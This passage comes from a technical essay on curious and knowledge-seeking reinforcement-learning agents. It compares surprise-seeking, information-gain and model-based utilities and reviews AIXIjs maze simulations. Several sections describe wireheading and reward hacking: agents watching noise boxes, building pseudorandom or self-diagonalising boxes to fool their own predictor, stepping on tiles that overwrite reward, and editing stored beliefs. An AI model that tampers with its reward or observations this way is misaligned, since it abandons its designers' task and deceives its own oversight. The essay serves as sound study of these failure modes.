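$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

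Here $h_t$ is the history up to time $t$, $V^\pi_\mu$ is the value of the agent's policy and $V^*_\mu$ is the value of the best policy for that environment. The agent eventually does as well from its current history onward as it would if it knew the environment. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, the entropy-seeking agent has this property in the class of all deterministic computable environments. AIXI does not, because at some point it judges that further exploration is not worthwhile. A knowledge-seeker gets its utility from exploring, so it has no competing reward to stop for.

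The guarantee is about surprise, and it is good evidence of learning only because surprise and learning coincide in deterministic worlds. In such worlds, the prior weight of the true program limits the agent's total surprise, so the agent cannot keep getting surprise from one source forever.

A noisy world is outside the class that the theorem covers. If the agent's hypotheses are extended to include it, the limit on total surprise acquires a second term:

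$$-\log_2 \xi(h) \le -\log_2 w_\mu - \log_2 \mu(h)$$

The left side is the agent's total surprise, where $\xi(h)$ is the probability of the history under all its hypotheses together. On the right, $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment, and $\mu(h)$ is the probability of the history under that environment. The first term is fixed and limits how much surprise can come from the agent's ignorance. The second is the surprise due to chance, which grows by 8 bits with every symbol on the random screen. In a deterministic world $\mu(h) = 1$, so the second term is zero.

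Proving the agent optimal in noisy worlds would not solve the problem, because the best policy for this utility may be to watch the screen forever. Orseau said in the MIRI interview that the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and "get addicted to it". Entropy-seeking agents have since done this in simulations.

The theorem has limits even without noise. *AIXIjs* recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" because of traps, which are states an agent can never leave. In a trap, no policy does better than any other, so every policy counts as optimal. A delusion box jammed on "always zero" would be a trap. An agent that jammed it by accident while exploring would never learn anything again, but it would still satisfy the definition of asymptotic optimality.

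*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives another exception, in which the world may end before the next observation. The agent gives a weight of 1/2 to each of two possible worlds. Action α produces an observation with a probability of 10%, and that observation would identify the world because it is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Action β produces an observation with a probability of 50%, but it is 0 in both worlds. The agent therefore assigns probability 0.05 to each of the two possible observations after α and 0.5 to the only possible observation after β. Adding up $-p \log_2 p$ over the observations gives 0.432 for α and 0.5 for β, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing about which world it is in. It makes this mistake because the sum leaves out the probability that no observation arrives. If the agent rescales the probabilities of the observations to add up to 1, the sum is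 1 bit for α and 0 for β. The exception matters for ideal agents because the probabilities in the standard universal prior do not add up to 1 either.

### A deterministic box and a limited agent

Established results about pseudorandom numbers suggest that a box may not need random hardware to surprise an agent with limited computing power. Neither Ring and Orseau nor Hibbard analyse this case, so applying those results to the box is an inference and not a published theorem.

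A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that expands a short random input, the seed, into a much longer sequence. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the standard definition: no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the output from a truly random sequence with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual standard for practical computation. Such an algorithm can therefore hardly do better than guess the next bit. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on programs that appear to qualify.

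*The Beautiful Deception* (2025) describes a simple example called LazyDigest, which joins a 256-bit seed to a counter and hashes the result. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The same seed always gives the same sequence, which can continue without limit, but an observer without the seed has no practical way to predict the next value.

Suppose an agent programs its box to display the output of a generator of this kind, one 8-bit symbol at a time. An ideal agent that wrote the seed gets no surprise. If an ideal agent does not know the seed, it can consider all $2^{256}$ possibilities, and each symbol eliminates all but about 1/256 of those that remain. After 32 symbols it has probably identified the seed and has received about 256 bits of surprise in total. A limited agent without the seed cannot do this search. If it makes the best prediction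 it can, giving every symbol a probability of 1/256, it receives 8 bits of surprise per step, even though the program is deterministic.

The limited agent must therefore not know the seed, even though it programmed the box. Ring and Orseau's agent cannot forget the seed, because its predictions depend on the full history of its actions. A practical agent could write down a seed, load it into the box and lose the record. In the MIRI interview, Orseau described work with Ring on environments that can read and change an agent's memory, and said that such changes seem difficult for the agent to detect. The agent could also avoid learning the seed by programming the box to derive it from something the agent has not observed, such as the exact nanosecond at which the program starts. If only a million starting times are plausible, the ideal agent can get at most about 20 bits from this box. A limited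 agent will go on being surprised by it unless it can test a million seeds.

The seed might also be stored in a part of the agent that does not make the predictions. Many deep-learning agents use one network to choose actions and another to predict what will happen next, given the latest observation and action. If the first network sets the seed and the second never receives it, the second will keep making errors even though the agent as a whole has the information to avoid them.

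Even an agent that has both the program and the seed can be surprised if it cannot run the program fast enough. Suppose each symbol takes a million rounds of hashing, and the agent's predictor has time for only a thousand rounds per step. As long as the box runs on faster hardware, it will produce each symbol before the predictor can compute it.

A chaotic simulation has a similar effect when the predictor's arithmetic is less precise than the box's. Suppose the box updates a number by the rule $x \to 4x(1-x)$ and displays "high" when $x$ is above 1/2 and "low" otherwise. The box starts at 0.300, but the agent's predictor has stored 0.301. The predictor is correct for seven steps. At the eighth, the box is at 0.45 and displays "low", while the predictor is at 0.72 and predicts "high". A more precise starting value would only postpone the first error, because small differences roughly double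 at each step. With the same starting value and the same arithmetic, there would be no errors.

A box could also exploit the agent's predictor by running an exact copy of it on the same history and displaying the symbol to which the copy assigns the lowest probability. With 256 symbols, the lowest probability is at most 1/256, so the agent receives at least 8 bits of surprise at every step. This requires neither randomness in the box nor forgetting by the agent. The predictor cannot learn to predict the symbol, because the box computes the predictor's probabilities before choosing it. This is a version of the diagonal argument from computability theory, and it applies to any agent whose predictor a box can run. Ring and Orseau's ideal agent is exempt only because no computer could run its predictor.

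*The Beautiful Deception* proposes that randomness is never an objective property of a system, only an experience of observers with limited computing power. This is controversial as a claim about physics, but it is true of this agent's reward, which depends only on the probabilities that the agent's own predictor assigns. The box's program therefore only needs to be too hard for that predictor, not secure against every practical computer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* suggests that many gaps in computing power smaller than those used in cryptography are likely to matter in machine learning.

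The agent can end up using the box without understanding any of this. If it learns by trial and error, it will repeat whatever actions led to large prediction errors, including those that set the box running. An agent that plans ahead also has an incentive to keep its predictor from learning to predict the box, because saving the seed or improving the predictor could reduce its future reward. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of self-deception than anything Ring and Orseau's ideal agents can do.

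## Does rewarding information gain remove the incentive?

Rewarding information gain removes the incentive to watch noise that the agent already understands, including noise from a delusion box. Orseau and colleagues designed the information-seeking agent, KL-KSA, with this in mind. The extent of the protection depends on the hypotheses the agent starts with, and it lasts only while the agent has something left to learn.

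### How the agent values an observation

KL-KSA keeps a weighted list of possible environments, as in the urn example, and some of them may involve chance. Let $w_i$ be the weight of environment $i$, and $\nu_i(o)$ the probability it gives to observation $o$ after the action the agent is considering. The agent's own forecast is the weighted average, or mixture, $\xi(o) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(o)$. After seeing $o$, the agent replaces each weight with

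$$w_i' = w_i\,\frac{\nu_i(o)}{\xi(o)}$$

and its utility is the information gain

$$\mathrm{IG}(o) = \sum_i w_i' \log_2 \frac{w_i'}{w_i}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new weights from the old ones. For any two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ the definition is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q)$ is the average number of extra bits of surprise for a forecaster who uses $Q$ when the outcomes follow $P$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

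The agent has to choose its action before it sees $o$, so it averages the information gain over its own forecast. Bayes' rule makes $w_i'/w_i$ equal to $\nu_i(o)/\xi(o)$, and after substituting this, $\xi(o)$ cancels:

$$\sum_o \xi(o)\sum_i w_i\frac{\nu_i(o)}{\xi(o)}\log_2\frac{\nu_i(o)}{\xi(o)} \;=\; \sum_i w_i \sum_o \nu_i(o)\log_2\frac{\nu_i(o)}{\xi(o)} \;=\; \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_i \,\|\, \xi)$$

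An action's value therefore equals the amount by which the hypotheses' predictions of its result differ. If the predictions are all the same, each $\nu_i$ equals the mixture and the action has zero value.

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) use the same identity for plans of many steps and credit it to Orseau and colleagues. The derivation does not change if $o$ stands for a sequence of observations. Longer plans matter because the first steps of a good plan may teach the agent nothing, as when it walks down a familiar corridor to a door it has never opened.

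Suppose that the agent has two equally likely hypotheses about a tile that sometimes gives off a signal. One puts the probability of a signal at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. Both agree that a nearby screen shows uniform noise over 256 symbols. The mixture gives the signal a probability of 1/2, so the first look at the tile has an expected surprise of 1 bit. Its expected information is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

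for the first hypothesis and, by symmetry, the same for the second.

| | Expected surprise | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the tile | 1.000 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Second look | 0.680 bits | 0.211 bits |
| Third look | 0.589 bits | 0.120 bits |
| Any look at the screen | 8 bits | 0 |

As with the urns, the two columns differ by the noise, which is 0.469 bits for the tile and 8 bits for the screen. An entropy-seeking agent would go to the screen, while KL-KSA would go to the tile.

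The returns from the tile fall quickly, so a second tile of the same kind soon becomes the better choice. This fits what Orseau told MIRI in 2013, when the paper was nearly finished. He expected the new agent to leave a source of information from time to time, explore elsewhere and come back, rather than be "a monomaniac agent".

### What Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved

The results apply to any countable class of hypotheses, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends, and to any prior over that class. Orseau and colleagues concentrate on the class of all computable environments, including those that involve chance, and use a prior based on Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours environments with short programs.

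"Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments" shows that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which is unusual. Any Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include the truth eventually predicts the results of the actions it takes, but one that always turns left may never find out what is on the right.

A proof that Cohen and colleagues give for a related agent shows where the stronger result comes from. They assume that the true environment $\mu$ is among the hypotheses and that the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. There is then only a finite amount of information to gain, so the expected gain from the most informative plan of any given length tends to zero. Every other plan of that length offers no more than the best one, so its expected gain tends to zero as well. The true environment is one of the terms in the sum above, which gives

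$$w_\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \xi) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_i \,\|\, \xi)$$

Suppose the true environment has a weight $w_\mu$ of 0.3 and the agent expects to gain less than 0.003 bits of information from pressing a red button. Its forecast of what the button does is then within 0.01 bits of the truth, even if the agent never presses it. The argument also depends on $w_\mu$ not shrinking towards zero, and Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, it does not. The guarantee covers only what the agent could do from its present position and does not extend to places it can no longer reach.

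The second result is that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information. Watching the screen in the example offered no information from the start because both hypotheses described the screen the same way. An agent that is still unsure about a noise source does have a reason to watch it. If a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.50 or 0.51, and both are equally likely, the expected information gain from the first flip is about 0.00007 bits. KL-KSA would ignore the coin while other actions offered more information, but might later study it for tens of thousands of flips.

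Finally, the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Suppose a chute leads to a sealed white room where all the hypotheses predict that every action will have the same result. The agent would gain no information by jumping in, and it would lose the chance to learn anything outside. In the MIRI interview, Orseau said that the agent gives no value to such actions.

If the hypotheses disagree about the colour of the room, the formula gives the jump some value. An agent with plenty of time should leave the jump until last, because it cannot come back, but once it had learned everything else, it would jump to learn the colour. The agent also cannot avoid a trap that none of its serious hypotheses predicts.

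### What the agent would do with a delusion box

A box that runs a known program adds no information, because all the agent's hypotheses agree on what the program does. This holds even if the program uses a radioactive decay detector, as long as the agent knows the odds. Surprise is different, because a random box can produce it without limit.

A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, leads to a more general statement, although Orseau and colleagues do not apply it to the delusion box in their summary of the results. Let $I$ be the expected information about which environment is the true one. For any program $d$ whose workings the agent knows,

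$$I\big(d(o^e)\big) \le I(o^e)$$

The inequality for information gain holds even when the box adds its own randomness, because scrambling an observation cannot add to what it reveals about its source. The corresponding inequality for surprise holds only when the box is deterministic. If the box reverses the tile's reading with probability 0.25, the two hypotheses predict a signal with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. The expected surprise is still 1 bit, but the expected information falls from 0.531 bits to 0.119.

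The agent may still try an unfamiliar box. Suppose it has four equally likely ideas about what the box does, and one trial would show which is right. The trial would give it 2 bits of information, nearly four times as much as the first look at the tile, so it tries the box first. After that it has nothing more to learn from the box and returns to the tile. Ring and Orseau accepted that their own knowledge-seeking agent might make the same kind of trial.

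KL-KSA may study the box for longer if the box is complicated. If the box produces symbols with a pseudorandom generator, an ideal KL-KSA agent finds them as attractive as a surprise-seeking agent would until it works out the seed. The agent is rewarded for learning the seed even if the seed has no bearing on anything else in the world, because information gain measures how much the agent learns, not what it learns about.

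This protection no longer holds when designers combine curiosity with a task reward, as they often do. Inq, an agent that Cohen and colleagues study, is an example. At each step it either explores, with a probability that rises with the expected information gain, or takes the action with the highest expected reward. They prove that, with probability 1, its value approaches that of the best possible policy in every computable environment, provided the agent does not become more and more far-sighted over time.

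Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to delusion boxes, although they do not discuss them. If a box lets the agent set its reward to the maximum, and the agent cannot get as much reward without it, the best policy is to use the box. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker might stop exploring before it found the box. Curiosity makes Inq more reliable at wireheading because Inq keeps exploring, though less and less often. As long as the box stays within reach, Inq ends up collecting nearly all the reward the box can provide.

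### How much there is to learn

Each expected gain is an expected reduction in the entropy of the weights, and entropy cannot fall below zero. The total gain that an agent can expect over its lifetime is therefore no more than the uncertainty it starts with:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{IG}_t\Big] \;\le\; H(w_{\text{start}})$$

In the tile example this limit is 1 bit, and the first three looks are expected to provide 0.862 bits of it. The limit can be low even when there are infinitely many hypotheses. If their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the entropy is only 2 bits, so at most 200 steps can have an expected gain, calculated at the start, of 0.01 bits or more.

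These are averages over the worlds that the agent considers possible. The tenth hypothesis on the list starts with a weight of 1/1024, so if it is true and the agent becomes certain of it, the agent gains 10 bits in total.

A prior over an infinite list of environments can have infinite entropy, and then the limit no longer applies. One example is the prior that gives each environment a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of its shortest program. Cohen and colleagues instead use $2^{-K(1+\varepsilon)}$, with a small positive $\varepsilon$, which gives complicated environments slightly less weight and makes the entropy finite.

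An agent that has learned everything expects no information gain from any action. Its utility therefore gives it no reason to enter or avoid the delusion box, or to leave once inside, so whether it enters depends on how it breaks ties.

Such an agent may know how its world works without knowing what is happening in it. Suppose it has learned that it rains on 30% of days, independently of everything else. Whether it is raining now is then noise to the agent, so looking out of the window has no value to it, although a person who wanted to know about the weather would still look. An agent in a complicated world might never finish learning how that world works, but one with only a few simple hypotheses could finish early.

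### When noise counts as information again

Two agents can make identical forecasts and still gain different amounts of information from the same observation. Suppose a machine flipped a fair coin before the agents arrived and will show the result on request. One agent has a single hypothesis, which gives heads a probability of 1/2. The other has two equally likely hypotheses, that the coin landed heads and that it landed tails. Both agents therefore forecast heads with a probability of 1/2. When the machine shows heads, the first agent gains no information about which hypothesis is true, while the second gains 1 bit.

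Information gain therefore depends on how much of its uncertainty an agent attributes to chance rather than to not knowing which hypothesis is true. If all of KL-KSA's hypotheses are deterministic, it cannot attribute any uncertainty to chance, so it would have as much incentive to watch static as the 2011 agent had.

Adding one hypothesis with chance may only reduce the problem. Suppose a screen shows fair coin flips, and the agent gives a weight of $c$ to the hypothesis that the flips are random. It divides the remaining weight equally among all the possible lists of the first 1,000 results. Each flip eliminates half of the surviving lists, but it was also only half expected under the random hypothesis, so $c$ does not change. The expected information per flip is

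$$1 - c \text{ bits}$$

for the whole thousand flips. With $c = 0$, where every hypothesis is deterministic, the agent gets the full bit each time. With $c = 1/2$ it can expect 500 bits in all from pure noise. The limit on total gain still holds, but the agent began with 501 bits of uncertainty. A prior that favours short programs does better here, because a program that lists 1,000 random results is long and starts with very little weight.

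A machine that keeps drawing new hidden parameters could exploit the same ambiguity. Suppose it sets a hidden probability to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance at the start of every round, then generates a series of signals with that probability. An agent could treat the entire process as a single hypothesis in which the draws are a matter of chance. Once it is sure of this hypothesis, it gains nothing from further rounds.

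An agent could also treat each round's parameter as a new fact about which world it is in. Each round then yields up to 1 bit of information gain. If the agent can build or restart the machine, it can keep collecting this reward indefinitely, even though each parameter tells it nothing about the next. The limit on total gain does not prevent this, because an endless series of independent 1-bit unknowns has infinite entropy.

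This case follows from the definitions and is not one of Orseau and colleagues' results. An agent that uses the class they concentrate on, the computable environments, is better protected than it may seem. There are uncountably many endless lists of parameters, so no countable class can contain them all. The computable class does contain the random machine itself, as one hypothesis with positive weight. If the agent's prior has finite entropy, its expected information gain from the machine is limited. The danger is greater for a practical agent whose designer gives it a new set of unknowns for each object or episode.

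A remark in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* suggests a possible remedy. The agent there has beliefs about the parameters of its environment, and these beliefs depend on further parameters, called hyperparameters. The usual reward is for information about the parameters, but it could be extended to include information about the hyperparameters. For the machine above, the hyperparameters would describe how it draws its probabilities. An agent rewarded only for learning about the hyperparameters would get no further reward from the machine once it knew that the two values were equally likely. It would also have no reason to learn which value was in force in the current round, even if that mattered.

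The guarantees fail in a different way if the truth is not among the hypotheses. Suppose the agent thinks that a screen shows a signal either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal weight on each, when the real figure is 50%. Each signal multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by nine, and each absence divides them by nine. The odds never settle, and whenever they return to even, the agent expects to gain another 0.531 bits from its next look. In 10,000 looks, the odds of such a random walk return to even about 79 times on average, and these returns alone would bring the agent more than 40 bits of expected gain. This exceeds the 1-bit limit set by its initial uncertainty because that limit is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, which are wrong here.

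The choice between the two definitions of information gain now also affects the total reward. If the reward is the drop in entropy, the gains and losses cancel, and the total never exceeds 1 bit. The agent would still go back to the screen, because it plans by expected gain, which is the same under both definitions.

### Utility computed on a model of the world

Hibbard's alternative gives the agent a goal other than learning. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then computes its utility from the state of the world in that model. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. He cannot see or hear them, but he is confident they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief. A film he watches in the evening does not affect this judgement, because he knows it is make-believe.

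In the formal version, the model $q_0$ is the single program, possibly with chance, that best explains the history $h$, after allowing for a prior that favours short programs. The model has internal states that the agent may not observe directly. If $z$ is one possible sequence of these states, the utility is an average over all of them:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

The agent described earlier, which had to state the value of an unseen variable, has a utility of this kind. If it overwrites its observations, $P(z \mid h, q_0)$ becomes less certain and its answers become less accurate.

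In Hibbard's second example, the agent can see the variable its reward depends on, an on-off value in the world that stays the same for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent earns a point for predicting the next value correctly. It can also overwrite its display with any value. During training, it finds that when it overwrites the display for a step or two and then stops, the earlier value comes back. Something other than the display must have been storing that value, so the agent's model has separate variables for the world and the display.

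The utility function refers to the variable in the world. An agent that leaves its display alone can predict three values out of four with certainty and has to guess the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it keeps the display overwritten, it has to guess every value and averages 0.5. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker, by contrast, would prefer the overwritten display.

Hibbard compares an agent that always looks with one that never does, but an agent could also look some of the time. Each value lasts for four steps, so one look after each new draw is enough. The agent could run the box for the other three steps without losing any points. Its utility gives it no reason to look more often than the task requires, or at parts of the world that the task doesn't involve.

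This depends on the agent's model being right about that part of the world. The designer does not know in advance what the model will look like, so the utility function starts as a description, such as "the environment variable that is observed", which the agent has to match to something in its model. Hibbard warns that the description may match no variable or several. The model can also be wrong. If random changes in the world coincide with one of the agent's actions during training, the agent may conclude that the action caused them.

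A worse error in the agent's model would bring the delusion back. Suppose the box was running throughout training, so that the agent never saw the stored value return. The simplest model that fits this history leaves out the world behind the display, and the agent may take the display to be "the variable that is observed". It could then show itself a constant value, predict it every time and average 1 point per step instead of 0.875. Hibbard does not discuss this case, but it follows from his definitions, since the agent can value only what its model contains.

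An agent with model-based utility therefore still needs a good way to explore. Hibbard gives his agents a separate training utility until they have learned their environment, and suggests mixing it with the model-based utility afterwards if they need to keep learning. He doesn't specify what the training utility should be. If it rewarded surprise, the agent might spend its training watching a random screen and finish with a poor model of everything else. Information gain would be a better choice if the agent's hypotheses allow for chance.

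## What did the formal agents do when they were simulated?

Ideal knowledge-seeking agents need unlimited computing power, so researchers have to simulate approximations in small worlds. Orseau and colleagues ran several toy experiments for their 2013 paper and reported that KL-KSA behaved as expected. The most direct test of the theory came later, when Aslanides and colleagues put the information-seeking agent and both entropy-seeking agents, Square and Shannon, in the same maze. The agents run in a web browser, on software that Aslanides describes in his thesis, *AIXIjs*. They use the same planning method, start with the same beliefs, and differ only in the line of code that defines their utility.

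### The maze and the planner

The maze is a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, some of which are walls. One tile holds a dispenser that gives the agent 100 points with 75% probability at each step it spends there. The agent starts in the top left corner, and at each step it moves to a neighbouring tile or stands still. It observes which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls and how many points it has just received. It loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. The dispenser looks like an empty tile until it gives out points. The knowledge-seekers do not value the points themselves, so receiving them matters only if it is surprising or informative.

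The agents plan six steps ahead. Five possible actions give 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences of that length, before counting the different observations that might follow. The planner therefore samples 600 imagined futures for each decision and concentrates on the promising ones. It also updates the agent's beliefs within each imagined future, because an information-seeking agent can value an action only by working out what it would learn. Sampling makes the agents' behaviour vary between runs, so Aslanides and colleagues ran each agent 50 times in the same maze, usually for 200 steps. An agent's exploration score is the share of reachable tiles it has visited.

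Each agent used one of two world models. An agent with the location model knew the layout of the maze and the probability that the dispenser would give a reward, but not where the dispenser was. It had one hypothesis for each of the 100 tiles, all equally likely at first, so it had log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits to learn. An agent with the tile model also had to discover the walls, and its model allowed any number of dispensers with different reward probabilities. It learned about each tile separately. If it had stood on a tile $n$ times without receiving a reward, it estimated the probability of a reward next time as $1/(n+2)$.

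### A noise tile next to the start

In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", Aslanides placed a tile that produces random observations next to the agent's starting position. The set of possible observations is so large that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to see elsewhere. Both entropy-seekers stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the information-seeker explored normally.

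*AIXIjs* calls this maze adversarial because it is designed to trap the entropy-seekers. The result shows that the incentive to watch noise affects even agents that plan only six steps ahead with a few hundred samples. It does not show how often these agents would get stuck in a maze that wasn't designed to trap them.

The information-seeker, KL-KSA, had an advantage because its hypotheses agreed about the noise tile. The experiment does not cover cases where the agent has a reason to watch noise, such as when it is still unsure about the source or has only deterministic hypotheses.

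### The dispenser as a noise source

The standard maze has no noise tile, but the dispenser gives rewards at random, which had much the same effect. The table shows the average exploration scores after 200 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Agent | Tile model | Location model |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeker (KL-KSA) | 98.8% ± 0.93 | 77.2% ± 20.6 |
| Square | 86.9% ± 7.8 | 66.2% ± 27.4 |
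| Shannon | 72.7% ± 10.0 | 65.9% ± 29.6 |

With the location model, the agent knows where the dispenser is once it has received a single reward. After that, the only thing it cannot predict is whether the dispenser will give a reward at the next step. The Shannon agent's expected surprise is 0.811 bits per step on the dispenser and zero elsewhere. The Square agent's expected utility is −(0.75² + 0.25²) = −0.625 on the dispenser and −1 elsewhere. Both agents therefore stay on the dispenser, and their average exploration levels off after about 150 steps. They would not stay on a dispenser that gave a reward every time, because they could predict it.

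The information-seeker has nothing more to learn once it has found the dispenser. The software breaks ties between equally good actions at random, so the agent then wanders around the maze and sometimes reaches new tiles. *AIXIjs* attributes the agent's lead of 11 percentage points at least partly to this random walk, so the lead is weak evidence that seeking information makes an agent explore better. The lead is also only a little over twice its standard error of about 5 points.

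The exploration score is also a poor measure of knowledge in this case. An information-seeker that finds the dispenser on its tenth step has learned all 6.64 bits and already knew where the walls were, but it may score low because it has visited few tiles. An unlucky agent may visit nearly the whole maze before it finds the dispenser, and so score high. This helps explain why the scores vary so much between runs.

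The tile model gives a fairer test, because an agent that finds one dispenser learns nothing about the other tiles. In one run, the information-seeker reached the dispenser at step 72 and then went on to unvisited tiles. On average, it had covered more than 90% of the maze by step 100. It led the Square agent by 11.9 points, only slightly more than with the location model, but the scores varied much less and the lead was more than ten times its standard error.

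The entropy-seekers also explored more with the tile model, and the formula for payments suggests why. If the agent knows that a tile is not a wall but has never stood on it, it estimates the probability of a payment as 1/2, so the expected surprise is 1 bit. A dispenser whose payment rate the agent knows well offers only 0.811 bits. The tile's expected surprise falls to 0.918 bits after one visit without a payment and to 0.811, the same as the dispenser's, after two. The entropy-seekers therefore have a reason to prefer new tiles for a while, but by this calculation they would eventually settle on the dispenser. The 200 steps may have been too few to see that happen.

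The information-seeker that scored 98.8% used a substitute for KL-KSA's information gain, which Aslanides found would have taken too long to calculate over all the tiles together. The program takes the estimated probability that each tile is a dispenser, scales these 100 numbers so that they add up to 1, and calculates their entropy. The agent's reward is the fall in that entropy. In a maze with one dispenser, this mostly rewards the agent for working out where the dispenser is.

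### Why the Shannon agent did worse than Square

The two entropy-seekers' scores were almost the same with the location model. With the tile model, Shannon fell 14 points behind. Aslanides suspects that the planner is partly responsible. When it decides which action to try next in an imagined future, it chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat{V}(a)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T_a}}$$

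The first term is the action's estimated value $\hat{V}(a)$, scaled by the planning horizon $m$ and by $\beta - \alpha$, the difference between the highest and lowest utility possible in one step. The second term is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried. $T$ is the number of samples that have reached this point, $T_a$ is the number that went on to take action $a$, and $C$ sets the size of the bonus.

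The other two agents have natural values for $\beta$ and $\alpha$, but the Shannon agent's utility has no upper limit. If $\beta$ is too high, the scaled values are close to zero and the bonus dominates, so the planner samples good and bad actions alike. If $\beta$ is too low, a few very improbable observations can have too much influence.

For example, suppose the agent has stood on an empty tile 30 times. It estimates the probability of a payment as 1/32, so a payment would bring 5 bits of surprise. This possibility adds only 5/32, or 0.16 bits, to the tile's expected surprise, and an exact planner would weight it accordingly. A planner with few samples and the wrong scale might overvalue the chance of a payment and keep returning to the tile. Shannon's low score is therefore not a reliable measure of what its reward encourages. *AIXIjs* lists how to scale the agent's utility as an open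 problem.

### Entropy-seekers that earned more points

Aslanides also found that, with the location model, both entropy-seekers earned more points on average than an agent that had the same planner and initial beliefs but was trying to maximise points.

They earned a lot because the maze's only source of noise was also its only source of reward, so an agent drawn to the noise stayed near the reward. This doesn't explain how they earned more than the reward-maximiser. In theory, no agent with the same beliefs can expect to do that.

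Aslanides considered two explanations, found neither convincing, and left the question open. One was that the planner finds sources of entropy more easily than sources of reward, but he increased the reward-maximiser's budget from 600 samples to 2,000 and got a similar result. The other was a bug in the planner that affects only agents with an external reward, which seemed unlikely because the agents share all their code except the definition of utility.

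The result doesn't contradict the theory, because the theoretical limit applies to an agent that plans exactly over its whole life, whereas this one samples futures only six steps long. But something in the software or the maze affected the agents in an unidentified way, which is a reason for caution about the smaller differences in exploration too.

The entropy-seekers' reward also depended on where the noise was. If the maze had contained a stronger noise source that gave no reward, they would have gone there instead, as they did in "Hooked on noise".

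### Tiles that overwrite what the agent receives

In all these mazes, the agents' sensors worked properly and the agents could not interfere with them. Another demonstration in *AIXIjs* adds a blue tile that overwrites the reward signal. Once the agent steps on it, every later reward is about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the programming language can safely represent, whereas the dispenser gives at most 100.

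Aslanides tested this tile with a reward-maximiser. The agent searched for the dispenser as usual until the blue tile was within six steps, then headed straight for it. After stepping on it, the agent had no incentive to do anything useful, because every action brought the same enormous reward. Ring and Orseau's Statement 1 predicts this behaviour for a reward-seeker that is sure its reward can be overwritten.

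*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) added more tiles of this kind. One changes the reward function so that every state of the world earns the maximum reward. Two others make the agent see reward dispensers everywhere, one by replacing its observations and the other by changing the process that produces them.

In the usual set-up, the reward arrives as a separate number, so a reward-maximiser that altered only its observations would gain nothing. Majha and colleagues therefore considered agents whose reward depends on their observations. These agents did use the two tiles, which amount to delusion boxes that can run only one program.

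The mazes were between 7 and 20 tiles wide. The agents sometimes missed the chance to use the tiles, but they used them consistently when they planned far enough ahead. Majha and colleagues give no run counts, so their simulations show that the behaviour can occur but not how often.

They also describe a kind of tampering that they did not simulate. With Hibbard's model-based utility, a cleaning robot could not improve its score by closing its eyes. But if the robot can edit its own memory, it could change its stored belief to "the room is clean". It could also replace the part of its program that updates beliefs, so that it treats any observation as evidence of a clean room.

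Information gain also depends on stored beliefs, though Majha and colleagues do not discuss curious agents. Suppose an information-seeker has found the dispenser and can reset the weights of its 100 hypotheses to their initial values. It could then gain 6.64 bits by finding the dispenser again. If its reward is the drop in entropy, as in AIXIjs, and the program treats the reset as an ordinary change in belief, the agent loses the same 6.64 bits when it resets. If its reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, the agent gains from both the reset and the relearning.

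So far, the overwriting tiles have been used to test only reward-maximisers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studies the problem in language models, but it too is about control over reward. There seems to be no well-known simulation in which a knowledge-seeking agent can control its own observations, so Statement 4 still lacks a direct test.

In theory, only the entropy-seekers should seek out a tile that permanently replaces their observations with random symbols. None of the three agents should choose a tile that shows a constant picture while there is anything left to observe elsewhere. But with the location model, the information-seeker could step on either tile by accident during its random walk and never see the maze again.

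## Would an agent rewarded for learning progress build its own puzzles?

An agent rewarded for learning progress would have no lasting reason to choose either of those tiles, because it cannot learn to predict random symbols and would soon have nothing left to learn from a constant picture. But a machine could show the agent symbols that look random and later give it the means to predict them. The agent would then make progress, and it could restart the machine with new symbols. In 2009, critics of Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity described such a machine.

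### From prediction errors to saved bits

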